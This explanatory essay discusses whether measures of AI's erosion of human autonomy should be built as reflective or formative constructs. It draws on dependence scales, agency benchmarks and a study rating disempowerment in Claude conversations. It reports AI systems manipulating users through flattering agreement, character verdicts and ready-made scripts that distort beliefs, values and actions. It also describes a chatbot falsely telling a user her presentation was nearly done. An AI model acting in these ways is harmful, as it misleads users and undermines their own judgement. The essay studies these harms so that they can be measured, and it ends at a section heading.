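# Should metrics of AI's erosion of human autonomy be built as formative or reflective constructs?

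## What autonomy-erosion metrics are, and what "formative" and "reflective" mean

Autonomy erosion is a decline that AI use causes in a person's ability or opportunity to judge, decide and act for themselves. Researchers and AI developers have begun to measure it, usually one component at a time. Some measure dependence, which is difficulty functioning or deciding without an AI system. Others measure offloading, which is handing a mental task to the system instead of doing it oneself, or manipulation, which is influence on beliefs or choices that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. What counts as autonomy erosion is still unsettled. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, lists autonomy erosion and manipulation as separate risks, but a developer who wants one overall number may well count manipulation as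 part of the erosion.

A metric normally combines several observations into a score. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental characteristics, offers two accounts of what such a score represents. In the reflective account, an underlying condition produces the observations, as an infection produces a fever and a cough. In the formative account, the observations produce or make up the thing measured, as rent, food and transport make up a household's cost of living. The two accounts call for different ways of building the score, and adding up the observations doesn't show which account applies.

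Suppose Dana has used a chatbot daily for a year. She now asks it what to decide, has stopped drafting her own messages, and feels uneasy when she cannot reach it. A researcher gives her one point for each of these changes, for a score of three.

Dana's three points may all be symptoms of one condition, a dependence on the chatbot that affects her decisions, her writing and her mood. Someone who knew only about her unease could then make a fair guess at the other two, and all three should fade if the dependence ended. But the points may instead have separate causes. She may have stopped drafting when her employer built a writing assistant into the mail program, started asking about decisions because she had just moved to a city where she knew nobody, and become uneasy after an outage on the day of a deadline. In that case, the score of three counts changes in how she lives with the chatbot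 that no single condition links, though the count may still be useful.

Real questionnaires contain a similar mixture. In the GAI (generative AI) Dependence Scale, Zhang, Leng and Xu ask respondents whether they copy AI-generated text unchanged and, under a separate heading of withdrawal symptoms, whether going without the AI makes them uncomfortable. Addiction research has the same difficulty. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* describes both accounts of the criteria in DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual of psychiatry. If the criteria are symptoms of one disorder, anything that distinguishes withdrawal from, say, interference with important activities counts as error, but if the criteria constitute the disorder, those differences are part of it. The paper calls the second approach "measurement by fiat" because an analyst or some other authority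 decides which criteria count.

### The four kinds of measure

Questionnaires ask people about their use of AI and their feelings about it. One example is the Generative AI Dependency Scale. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Dependency* describes the scale's development in six studies with 1,333 participants from the United States and Singapore.

A human or a language model can rate real conversations by grading their transcripts for signs of trouble. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rated 1.5 million conversations this way.

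Some tests compare what people can do with an AI assistant to what they can do once it is taken away. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes a long-run version, in which evaluators check whether repeated support leaves users more, equally or less able to act independently.

Benchmarks of model behaviour score how an AI system responds to simulated users rather than real ones. *HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), scored 25 models on six behaviours, such as leaving important decisions to the user, with 500 test messages per behaviour. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), used 809 metrics and 48,540 simulated conversations across ten models.

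Questionnaires score people, conversation ratings score transcripts, and benchmarks score models. The difference matters because a claim that two indicators are correlated is always about a particular set of cases. Two bad habits might be correlated across chatbots, because the same training produced both, even if the corresponding harms are not correlated across the people who use them.

### The reflective model

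A construct is an attribute that a researcher wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as Dana's dependence. An indicator is an observed item, rating or behaviour that the researcher uses to measure it. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) gives melancholia as an example of a construct, with depressed mood, tiredness and sleep disturbance among its indicators. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. It is a property of the interpretation, not of the questionnaire, so Dana's three points could be good evidence of how much she uses a chatbot but poor evidence that she could not manage without one.

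A measurement model states how the construct and its indicators relate. The reflective model has one equation for each indicator:

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's score on indicator i, and η (eta) is that person's level on the construct. The loading λᵢ (lambda) is how strongly the construct affects the indicator. The error term εᵢ (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the indicator, including misread questions and anything specific to that item. Published versions often add a constant, which only shifts the scale.

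Perceived job autonomy is a standard example of a reflective construct. Edwards, in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, illustrates it with three items about doing one's work in one's own way, determining how the work gets done and making one's own decisions. An employee who feels free at work will tend to agree with all three because of that feeling. The items are deliberately near-paraphrases because each is meant to capture the whole construct, so dropping any one would not change its meaning.

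If one cause drives several indicators, they should correlate, and the model gives the size of the correlation. Put every variable on a standardised scale, with a variance of 1, and suppose that the first item has a loading of 0.8 and the second a loading of 0.7. The errors have nothing to do with η or with each other, so the two items share only what they both get from η. Their correlation is then the product of the loadings:

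r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂ = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The square of each loading is the share of that item's variance that the construct accounts for, which is 0.64 for the first item and 0.49 for the second. Error accounts for the rest.

If a third item has a loading of 0.6, the model implies two more correlations, 0.48 and 0.42. Internal consistency is how strongly indicators correlate with one another, and researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. For k standardised items with an average correlation of r̄, alpha equals k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄). The average correlation among the three items is about 0.49, which gives an alpha of about 0.74. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so a long questionnaire can reach a high value even when its items are fairly weakly correlated.

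Testing these predictions takes at least four indicators. Edwards points out that a model with three indicators fits perfectly, because it has exactly enough free loadings to reproduce the three correlations. With four indicators, there are six correlations but only four loadings, so the model restricts the values the correlations can take together. For example, r₁₂ × r₃₄ must equal r₁₃ × r₂₄, since both products equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. Data that violate this restriction count against a single common cause, but a good fit is weaker evidence for one than it may seem, because indicators with no common cause can show the same pattern by chance.

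### The two formative models

"Formative" covers two models that people often run together. In the causal-formative model the arrow of causation turns round, and a single equation has the construct on the left:

η = Σ γᵢxᵢ + ζ

Σ means "add up over all the indicators". Each coefficient γᵢ (gamma) is one indicator's weight, which is its effect on the construct while the other indicators stay fixed. The term ζ (zeta) stands for the causes of the construct that the researcher left out.

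Socioeconomic status is the usual example. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, define it as a person's overall standing in a society's system of stratification, with education, income and occupational prestige as causes. A degree or a rise in pay improves someone's standing, but higher standing does not give them a degree. Family connections might also improve it, but they are not among the listed causes, so ζ includes their influence.

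This equation cannot be estimated alone, because η is unobserved and the data therefore do not determine the γs or the size of ζ. Researchers have to add at least two reflective measures that the construct affects, directly or indirectly. Bollen and Bauldry use survey answers from 483 Americans to model perceived health. They treat seeing a doctor because of illness, and two questions about being in hospital or disabled, as its causes, and self-rated health and satisfaction with health as its effects. Asking whether a whole questionnaire is reflective or formative can therefore be too coarse, since it may contain both kinds of indicator.

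The composite drops the idea of a hidden quantity:

C = Σ wᵢxᵢ

C is the score, and wᵢ is each indicator's weight, or share of the total. There is no error term because C is exactly the weighted sum of the indicators. The weights do not estimate causal influence. A researcher may set them equal, ask experts to choose them or fit them to predict some outcome, in which case they can change when the outcome changes. A benchmark pass rate is a simple composite in which each of n tests scores 1 or 0 and has a weight of 1/n. A composite can be inaccurate even without an error term, since its indicators may contain plenty of error.

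The two formative models differ in whether the researcher claims that the construct exists apart from its items. A researcher using a causal-formative model of dependence makes this claim, so discovering a missing cause means that the list was incomplete, but the dependence was there all along. A composite is defined by its items, so adding one produces a different score with a different meaning.

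Neither formative model predicts how its indicators will correlate, because neither explains why they vary. Zero or negative correlations are therefore compatible with both. Avila and colleagues give the example of life stress, with job loss, divorce and a death in the family as indicators. All three add to a person's stress, and it would be strange to drop divorce from the measure because divorced people had not also lost their jobs.

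Having varied indicators does not make a construct formative. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, shows that socioeconomic status has several defensible models. It can be an underlying social position that shows in schooling and income, which is a reflective model. It can be an index of resources, which is a composite. Or resources can cause a social position that then has visible effects, such as how others rank the person. The choice among these models depends on the construct's definition, not its name.

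### Where the distinction came from

Charles Spearman's 1904 study of intelligence, the first factor analysis, treated intelligence as the cause of the scores used to measure it, and for decades most psychometric work assumed the same direction. Sociologists found that this assumption fit their work poorly. According to Avila and colleagues, a group led by Curtis noted in the 1960s that valid indicators of one sociological construct could be unrelated or inversely related. In 1964 the sociologist Hubert Blalock distinguished "cause" from "effect" indicators, apparently for the first time. The word "formative" came from marketing research in the early 1980s, where it originally referred to composites, which is one reason its use is still muddled.

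The idea reached a wide audience in psychology in 1991, when Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox published a critique of conventional measurement advice in *Psychological Bulletin*. Bollen and Davis (2009), in *Causal Indicator Models*, recall that interest seemed to grow in response. The idea has never been generally accepted. Edwards rejects formative measurement outright, while Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, defend the causal-formative version.

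### What the choice changes in practice

Suppose the researcher who scored Dana now has answers from a thousand people, and giving up one's own drafting correlates only weakly with the other two indicators. On a reflective model, drafting is a poor item, and dropping it will probably raise alpha without changing the construct. On a formative model, dropping it removes writing from the definition of autonomy erosion, so people whose only loss is that they no longer write will score zero. Kruasom calls the cumulative result of such deletions construct drift, in which the scale appears more and more reliable while covering less and less of the construct it is meant to measure.

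The choice of weights also matters more for formative measures than for reflective ones. When indicators correlate highly, most sensible weightings rank people in nearly the same order, and Avila and colleagues report that weighting makes little difference to reflective scales. When indicators are only loosely related, as they can be in a formative measure, different weights can change the ranking. In the results of Sturgeon and colleagues, Anthropic's models supported human agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. A large enough weight on that behaviour would put Meta's models ahead, and correlations in the data can't determine how large the weight should be.

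The two accounts also call for different evidence of validity. High internal consistency (alpha) and a good fit to one common factor are evidence for a reflective scale, though not proof. For a formative metric, alpha is irrelevant, and the main evidence is that the indicators cover the whole definition and that the score relates as expected to other variables. Edwards considers it unjustified to relabel a scale as formative because its alpha is low, since a low alpha may only mean that the items are bad.

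Finally, suppose that Dana goes back to writing her own messages and her score falls from three to two. If the score reflects one underlying dependence, a change in one indicator alone is weak evidence of improvement, and the researcher should wait to see whether her unease and her requests for decisions decline too. If the score is a composite, the full one-point drop is real as soon as she starts writing, and it gives no reason to expect the other two indicators to change. In the causal-formative model, writing again should lower her dependence somewhat, by an amount that depends on γ, unless something in ζ has raised it again.

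## Defining the construct and sorting its indicators

What the researcher set out to measure determines whether Dana's three points are symptoms of one condition or a tally of separate changes. A usable definition specifies who or what has the property, and whether the property is an ability, an event or a feeling. It also needs a baseline, since low autonomy is an erosion only if autonomy used to be higher or would otherwise have been. These decisions come before any statistics because each can change an indicator's role.

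### Whose property it is

"Dependence" can describe a person who struggles without a chatbot, a conversation in which someone acts that way, a model that encourages it, or a population in which it is common. Figures for one don't convert into figures for another. Suppose 1,000 people have 50 conversations each in a month, and 20 of the 50,000 conversations show severe dependence. The rate per conversation is 0.04%, but the share of people affected could be anywhere from 0.1%, if one person had all 20, to 2%, if 20 different people had one each.

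The unit also limits which indicators a researcher can use. A transcript may show Dana asking whether to accept a job, but it can't show that she used to make such decisions alone. Wang, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feeling Better*, distinguish four scales for evaluating chatbots that give emotional support: a single response, a conversation, a series of conversations over weeks or months, and the end of the service, when a model changes or shuts down. They want researchers to study the whole series, because a suggestion that helps once may weaken a person's ownership of decisions if the chatbot keeps giving it as a directive. They coded the titles and abstracts of 91 papers on emotional dialogue and found none that measured users' capacities as an outcome or evaluated a system over repeated use.

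### Abilities, events and feelings

Andriella and colleagues define the erosion of autonomy as a gradual reduction in a person's capacity, opportunity or motivation to decide and act independently. People can lose one of these and keep the others. A pharmacist whose employer hands dosing decisions to software immediately loses the opportunity to make them, but may keep the skill for years. A single event may involve none of these losses, as when someone who could have written an accurate message herself sends a chatbot's draft that misrepresents her views.

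Data on how free people feel are easy to collect but hard to interpret. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction, distinguishes material autonomy (real authority over decisions and the practical capacity to use it) from perceived autonomy (the sense of being free). One concern in the literature it reviews is that AI systems can manipulate the sense of freedom.

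Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied perceived agency in 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Participants recorded short video diaries in the spring of 2025, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Participants most often reported greater agency, describing gains in getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions, handling relationships and, less often, dealing with institutions. These gains mattered more to them than the chatbots' mistakes. A chatbot assured Rhonda, a business owner, several times that her investor presentation was nearly finished, but it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, and said AI had taken her from 60 percent of her potential to over 80.

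Travis, another participant, was relieved to have help with data analysis, but he had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". He might well report feeling more capable on a questionnaire about AI, but a test of mental arithmetic might show that his skill had declined. Beacock and colleagues didn't test anyone's abilities, so they can't tell which gains were real. They acknowledge that some may be illusory or may come at the expense of later skill. They also recruited heavy users on purpose, and the sample is too small to represent chatbot users in general.

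Even so, the study is a good reason to keep felt and exercised autonomy separate. A researcher who treats them as reflective indicators of one construct predicts that they rise and fall together, but manipulation that leaves people feeling free would raise felt autonomy while lowering exercised autonomy. Measures of engagement and efficiency have a similar defect. Andriella and colleagues point out that a robot that anticipates everything its user wants will score well on these measures because the user does less.

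### The baseline

In the interviews, the people who perceived the largest gains had unstable lives. Angela had lost a parent, felt estranged from her friends and family, and used a chatbot as trainer, adviser and "big sister". Isaac, who had a settled life and had felt in control of it since childhood, reported no gain. We would learn little about what AI had done to either of them from comparing the two.

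The most obvious baseline is the person's own earlier level, but other things change too. Dana moved to a city where she knew nobody, and she might have become less sure of her decisions without any chatbot. Wang and colleagues suggest a way to allow for this when measuring resilience:

R = E[ g(cₖ₊₁) − Ê[ g(cₖ₊₁) | cₖ, εₖ ] ]

cₖ stands for a person's capacities at session k, g combines them into one index, and εₖ is the stress they meet before the next session. The term with Ê is the level that people with the same starting point and stress typically reach. R is the average gap between the actual level and the expected one. If Dana falls from 70 to 55 after her move, and people who start at 70 and move usually fall to 60, her raw decline is 15 points but her gap is −5.

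To estimate how much of that gap the chatbot caused, a researcher needs similar people who did not use one, ideally because a randomised trial assigned them not to. If most people in the comparison group that sets the expected level also rely on chatbots, their autonomy may decline too. The expected level then falls with it, and the score doesn't show the shared decline.

Ratios need the same care. Wang and colleagues propose a rough measure of dependence, the share of emotional episodes that a person takes to the AI system rather than managing alone or discussing with other people. If Dana used to take two episodes a month to the chatbot and three to friends, and managed five alone, her share was 20%. After the move she has no friends nearby, and those three conversations stop. Her share rises to two in seven, or 29%, although she uses the chatbot no more than before.

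Wording can change the baseline without anyone noticing. Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality *are* inaccurate, whereas Anthropic's summary of the study refers to beliefs that *become* less accurate. Someone who falsely believes in a government plot before talking to a chatbot, and believes in it just as firmly afterwards, is disempowered on the first wording but not on the second. Sharma and colleagues avoid this problem when they judge interactions, because they call an interaction disempowering only if it moves the user in the wrong direction.

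### Testing an indicator

After defining the construct, a researcher can ask what role each indicator plays. Kruasom lists five possible roles. An indicator may be an effect of the construct, a cause of it, a component of it, a proxy for something nobody has measured directly, or an input that a rule adds to the score. Several tests help to sort indicators into these roles.

The first step is to determine which way causation runs between dependence and the indicator. If becoming less dependent on her chatbot would lead Dana to draft her own messages again, drafting is an effect of her dependence, or a reflective indicator. If drafting her own messages again would make her less dependent, it is a cause, or a formative indicator. Both may be true, in which case neither a purely reflective nor a purely formative model describes the situation.

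We can tell whether an indicator is part of a construct's meaning by asking whether dropping it would change what is measured. Stenner, Burdick and Stone (2008), in *Formative and Reflective Models*, compare a reading test with a scale on which a teacher records facts such as whether a child gets free school lunches, has newspapers at home or has repeated a grade. Both might predict how well the child reads. The test would still measure reading with two or three fewer questions, but dropping two or three items from the teacher's scale could change what it measures.

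Another question is whether the indicator has to move with the others. Effects of a common cause should move together, while causes and components may but don't have to. Education and income, for example, are correlated in most populations, so a correlation doesn't rule out a formative model.

Indicators that are effects of one construct should also share causes and consequences, apart from whatever is specific to each item. Suppose loneliness predicts who feels uneasy when the chatbot is unavailable but not who stops drafting, and the reverse is true of workplace software. It would then be implausible that a single dependence causes both the unease and the loss of drafting.

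The most informative test is to change one indicator alone. If Dana's employer removed the writing assistant from the mail program, she would have to write her own emails. Her dependence should then fall if giving up drafting was one of its causes, but not if it was only a symptom. Checking whether it fell requires a separate measure of dependence, such as how well she manages in a week without the chatbot. Her unease and her requests for decisions aren't enough by themselves, because they might stay the same in either case.

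Kruasom warns that the omission and interchangeability tests are useful but fallible. When the tests give conflicting results, evidence from interventions should usually count for more than evidence from correlations, because correlations can arise in too many ways.

### Why correlations and model fit cannot settle the direction

Suppose a survey covers Dana's three changes and a fourth, checking with the chatbot before speaking in meetings. In one scenario, dependence causes all four, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The correlation between any two changes is then the product of their loadings, so the six correlations are 0.56, 0.48, 0.40, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30.

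In another world, some people's jobs keep them in front of a chatbot all day. Heavy use causes the four changes, with the same four coefficients, and the changes then make people dependent. Dependence is now the result of the indicators, but the six correlations are the same, and so is Cronbach's alpha, at about 0.74. A one-factor model fits perfectly in both worlds, because r₁₂ × r₃₄, r₁₃ × r₂₄ and r₁₄ × r₂₃ all equal 0.168. A larger sample would only estimate the same numbers more precisely. In the second world, the common cause is hours of use, so it would be a mistake to call it dependence.

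Similar patterns can arise in other ways. Kruasom mentions indicators that affect one another directly, and correlations that come from the method of measurement. If unease makes Dana consult the chatbot more, her unease and her chatbot use will be correlated without a common cause. If some respondents agree with every statement they read, all the items will be correlated.

A good statistical fit can be misleading. In 1979 Perline, Wainer and Wright analysed records of 490 people in a parole study with a Rasch model, which places people and yes-or-no items on one scale. The nine items included having a high-school diploma, having no history of opiate or barbiturate use, and planning to live with a spouse or children. The data seemed to fit overall, although one check found serious instability in the items, and the researchers proposed that the scale measured an ability to complete parole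 without violations. But that ability does not cause people to have diplomas. Stenner, Burdick and Stone conclude that the construct was probably formative, and that no Rasch analysis could have revealed this, because the model describes associations without manipulating any variables.

For better evidence, Kruasom recommends using the order of events, experiments, and theoretical reasons for ruling out particular causal paths. For instance, a researcher could randomly assign some people to write without AI for a month and see whether their dependence changes.

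### A worked case: disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic to their own values, or their actions are misaligned with those values. "Situationally" means within whatever circumstances a person is in, so a prisoner who understands her position and acts on her values is still empowered in this sense.

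The paper illustrates the three parts with a man deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure him, without his noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or he might understand the facts and value the forest but, because he is short of time, submit an AI-written public comment that misstates his position.

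A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about an illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment, but the patient isn't actually disempowered if the doctor acts as the patient would want. The researchers counted disempowerment as "actualized" only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

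They sampled about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three of these covered the potential for distortion, with one scale for each kind. The other four covered "amplifying factors", which the researchers expected to make disempowerment more likely. The table combines their results with the approximate rates Anthropic published, and adds the role each scale plays under their definition.

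| Scale | Role | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Component | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | Component | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | Component | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | Supposed cause | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | Supposed cause or correlate | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | Supposed cause or correlate | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
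| Authority projection | Supposed cause or correlate | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Action distortion is the most common of the three distortions at the moderate level and the rarest at the severe level, so which distortion is most widespread depends on the severity threshold. Rates also vary by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion, compared with under 1% in software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of use. A chatbot's overall rate could therefore fall just because more programmers started using it.

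Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer. The researchers detected actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actual action distortion in 0.018%, and actual distortion of value judgements in none. They think these figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret something may never return to the chatbot to mention it.

To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same level in 74% of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%. That is respectable agreement for such subjective judgements, but it comes from comparison with only one person, and severe cases are so rare that a few one-level mistakes could change the rates considerably. In a separate test, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked moderate or severe on some scale.

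### Sorting the items by role

The three distortions are components of disempowerment. Without value judgements, the definition would not cover the person who has been talked out of caring about the forest. The distortions need not occur together, as the misleading public comment shows. They also tend to arise in different ways. Flattering agreement was the most common mechanism for distorting beliefs, verdicts on people's character for distorting value judgements, and complete scripts for distorting actions. Reality distortion usually escalated during a conversation, while the other two mostly stayed level. Correcting the man's belief about the scrubland would end that part of his disempowerment without necessarily changing the rest.

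A composite suits this definition better than a causal-formative model because Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment as the distortions themselves, not as a further state that the distortions cause. Each rating of potential is a proxy for a distortion that the transcript seldom shows directly.

These items could play a different role in a metric of users rather than conversations. Some people may have a general tendency to hand over their judgement, which leads them both to ask a chatbot for moral verdicts and to send the messages it writes unedited. Those behaviours would be effects of the tendency, so a reflective model would be reasonable, but the construct would be different from the one measured in conversations.

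The amplifying factors fall outside the definition. A person in acute crisis who gets accurate information and makes her own decisions is vulnerable but not disempowered. Disempowerment potential rose with the severity of each factor, mostly step by step. We would expect this if the factors were causes, but it doesn't prove that they are, because the same model rated both from the same transcript and the scales overlap. "You know better than me" is an example of moderate authority projection, and "I only trust your ethical guidance" is an example of severe value judgement distortion. A single remark like these could raise both ratings and create part of the correlation.

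Vulnerability is the most plausible cause among the four, since a bereavement or an eviction usually begins outside the conversation. Reliance is harder to classify. The researchers expected it to increase disempowerment, but they add that it can indicate an eroded capacity for independent decisions, which would make it partly a result of earlier erosion.

Expressed regret is an effect, because when users said "it wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude had drafted, the misaligned action had already taken place. Regret is an unreliable sign, though, because it also depends on users noticing that something went wrong, and most users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them.

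Approval ratings are unreliable for the same reason. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, but stayed above average for actual reality distortion. The drop is less informative than it looks because the signs often included regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. For value judgements, the researchers had found no confirmed cases on which to check their classifier. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a less disempowering reply. Still, a developer who took lower approval to indicate more disempowerment would often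 have the relationship backwards.

### What goes wrong in a single sum

Sharma and colleagues do not add up their seven scales, but a developer who wanted one number might, scoring each scale from 0 for none to 3 for severe. Suppose a bereaved man in acute crisis scores 3 for vulnerability, 2 for attachment and 2 for reliance. The chatbot gives him accurate information, encourages him to phone his sister and leaves his decisions to him, so he scores 0 on the other four scales and his total is 7. A calm, confident woman with no attachment to the chatbot asks about a government plot. The chatbot tells her the plot is real and decides for her what to do about it. She scores 3 for reality distortion and 2 for action distortion, so her total is 5. His conversation therefore ranks as more disempowering, although only hers involves any distortion.

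If vulnerability causes distortion, the sum counts it twice, once directly and once through its effects. Researchers also can't use the score to test whether vulnerable people are at greater risk, because the score already includes their vulnerability. And a developer could improve the score by turning away people in crisis, without changing how the AI replies to anyone else.

Adding regret would introduce another error, because the score would rise when a chatbot helped someone recognise an earlier mistake but not when it kept them deceived.

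Fitting a reflective model to the seven scales would not solve the problem, because it risks construct drift. If attachment, reliance and authority projection correlated most strongly, an analyst might keep those and drop the distortions, leaving a measure of closeness to a chatbot.

A better design keeps the three distortions in the score, records the amplifying factors separately as possible predictors, and uses regret as an imperfect check on whether the potential became actual. A MIMIC ("multiple indicators, multiple causes") model makes the same separation statistically by treating some variables as causes of the construct and others as its effects. Kruasom notes that even in such a model, a cause is not necessarily a formative indicator, because it may only tend to come before the construct.

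### Whether reliance and lost skills belong

This sorting depends on a definition that other researchers would dispute. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities, and deferring to an AI or relying on one is not enough. Losing a skill counts only if the skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, judging it by one's own values or acting on those values. Their example of harmless deskilling is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

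Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, treat deskilling and addiction as harms in themselves and argue that AI safety research neglects them. In a keyword search of some 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025, they found ten on cognitive and mental health and none on deskilling. They suggest this is partly because detecting such harms may require following a person across many dialogues. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also seems to treat deskilling as a harm. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the report's discussion of risks to human autonomy cites a study in which clinicians' tumour detection rate in colonoscopies was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance.

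The colonoscopy case might qualify even under the narrower definition, because spotting a tumour is a way of seeing the world accurately. Dana's drafting is a better test of the disagreement. If she can no longer write a difficult message herself, but the chatbot's versions express exactly what she means, she has lost nothing that Sharma and colleagues would call empowerment. But if autonomy erosion is a decline in the ability to judge, decide and act for oneself, she has lost some autonomy, and the score should include the lost skill.

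However, a researcher who prefers the broader definition can't just reclassify the reliance scale as a component, because its mild and severe levels describe different things and need separate indicators. The mild level describes habitual checking, which may be harmless or may cause a later loss of skill. Someone at the severe level cannot function without AI and is therefore already dependent on it.

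## Objections to formative constructs, and the replies

Scoring disempowerment as a composite of three distortions assumes that formative measurement is sound, and many psychometricians deny this. Guyon writes in *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* (2018) that most authors now reject formative measurement. Bollen and Diamantopoulos subtitled their defence of it "A Minority Report". Edwards treated it as potentially viable in earlier work but later came to oppose it.

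Bollen and Diamantopoulos answer seven common criticisms of causal-formative indicators and find three recurring faults. Critics confuse these indicators with composite ones, argue in circles, or treat problems that affect all indicators as if they were unique to causal-formative ones. The first fault matters most for anyone building a metric, because an objection that holds for one kind of indicator may not hold for the other.

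### Mixed dimensions and missing error

Edwards compares a formative construct to a badly written survey question. Suppose a question asks a manager for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and help to colleagues. A low rating could refer to any of the three, so most survey designers would ask three separate questions. Edwards argues that adding up the three answers brings the ambiguity back.

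Knowing the weights in a formative score isn't enough to tell what drives differences in it, because the spread of each indicator matters too. Suppose a score adds a person's weekly hours of offloading to a 1-to-5 rating of emotional reliance, meaning how much they turn to an AI system for comfort. The standard deviation is 10 for the hours and 1 for the ratings, and the two indicators are uncorrelated. The variance of the sum is then 10² + 1² = 101, and offloading accounts for 99% of it, although both indicators have a weight of 1. Standardising them would balance the score in this sample. But if the researcher then used the same scoring in a firm where everyone has to use AI for the same tasks, offloading would hardly vary, and employees' scores would differ mainly because of emotional reliance.

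One reply is that a single state can have several causes. Lightning, a cigarette end or a fallen power line can start a forest fire, but that doesn't make the word "fire" ambiguous. Bollen and Bauldry expect causal indicators to have conceptual unity, meaning that they all correspond to the definition of one dimension. Composite indicators need not have this unity, so Edwards's objection applies to them. Two people can have the same composite total for different reasons, and only the separate scores show those reasons.

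Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011), in *Avoiding measurement dogma*, describe a related problem with reflective scales. Truly reflective indicators are like a set of thermometers, where anyone who knows the long-run average reading of one doesn't need the others. Depression questionnaires aren't like this, since a doctor who knows how well a patient sleeps will still want to know whether the patient is planning suicide. However, they largely agree with Edwards about mixed constructs. They report that in comparative studies, many specific variables have consistently given better prediction and understanding than a few global ones.

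Edwards also objects that formative models leave out measurement error. The causal-formative equation has an error term, ζ, but Diamantopoulos (2006), in *The error term in formative measurement models*, shows that it represents causes missing from the model, not measurement error. The model treats the indicators as exact. Even reports of parental income rarely are, because people misremember it or prefer to keep it private, and reports of AI use are unlikely to be better. Such errors bias the weights. Suppose one more point of true offloading raises dependence by 0.5 points, but random error makes up 30% of the variance in reported offloading. If offloading is unrelated to the other causes, its estimated weight will be about 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

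This criticism of the simplest model is fair, but ordinary regression has the same weakness, and there is a known way to fix it. The researcher can ask several questions about offloading, use the answers to estimate a latent variable for true offloading, and put that variable in the equation in place of the single answer. In *A call for theory to support the use of causal-formative indicators* (2017), Hardin nevertheless considered it unresolved how to establish the reliability of such indicators. Bollen and Diamantopoulos took up Hardin's questions in *Notes on Measurement Theory for Causal-Formative Indicators* (2017). Composites need similar care because, as Kruasom notes, treating one as free of error may distort its relationships with other variables.

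### Causes, parts and answers

A cause has to be distinct from its effect, and Edwards argues that formative models often violate this condition. If satisfaction with pay is part of overall job satisfaction, a rise in pay satisfaction is itself a rise in job satisfaction, not a cause of one. Likewise, the three distortions in the Claude conversations are forms of disempowerment rather than causes of it.

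Edwards adds that a questionnaire answer cannot cause the thing it records. When Dana ticks a box saying she no longer drafts her own messages, the tick doesn't make her dependent, though giving up drafting might.

Neither point counts against composites, because their weights are not causal effects, as Bollen and Bauldry explain. The point about parts rules out a causal-formative model of disempowerment, but not a causal-formative model of a distinct state, such as dependence, that results from what people do. The point about answers only requires more careful wording, because the behaviour is the cause and the answer is a fallible record of it. Bollen and Diamantopoulos persuaded Hardin that constructs exist independently of their measures and that theory determines whether an indicator causes a construct or measures it.

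Guyon would still keep causal-formative models out of psychology. On this view, a psychological attribute exists only if people can perceive its manifestations, so a latent variable with causes but no manifestations of its own cannot be one. Guyon does accept an index without an error term for social conditions such as socioeconomic status or exposure to discrimination. The argument depends on a pragmatist philosophy of mind that many researchers would reject. But anyone who thinks that offloading and emotional reliance cause a further state of eroded autonomy still faces the practical question of how other people would notice that someone was in that state. Researchers also need an answer to estimate such a model statistically.

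### Identification and the MIMIC model

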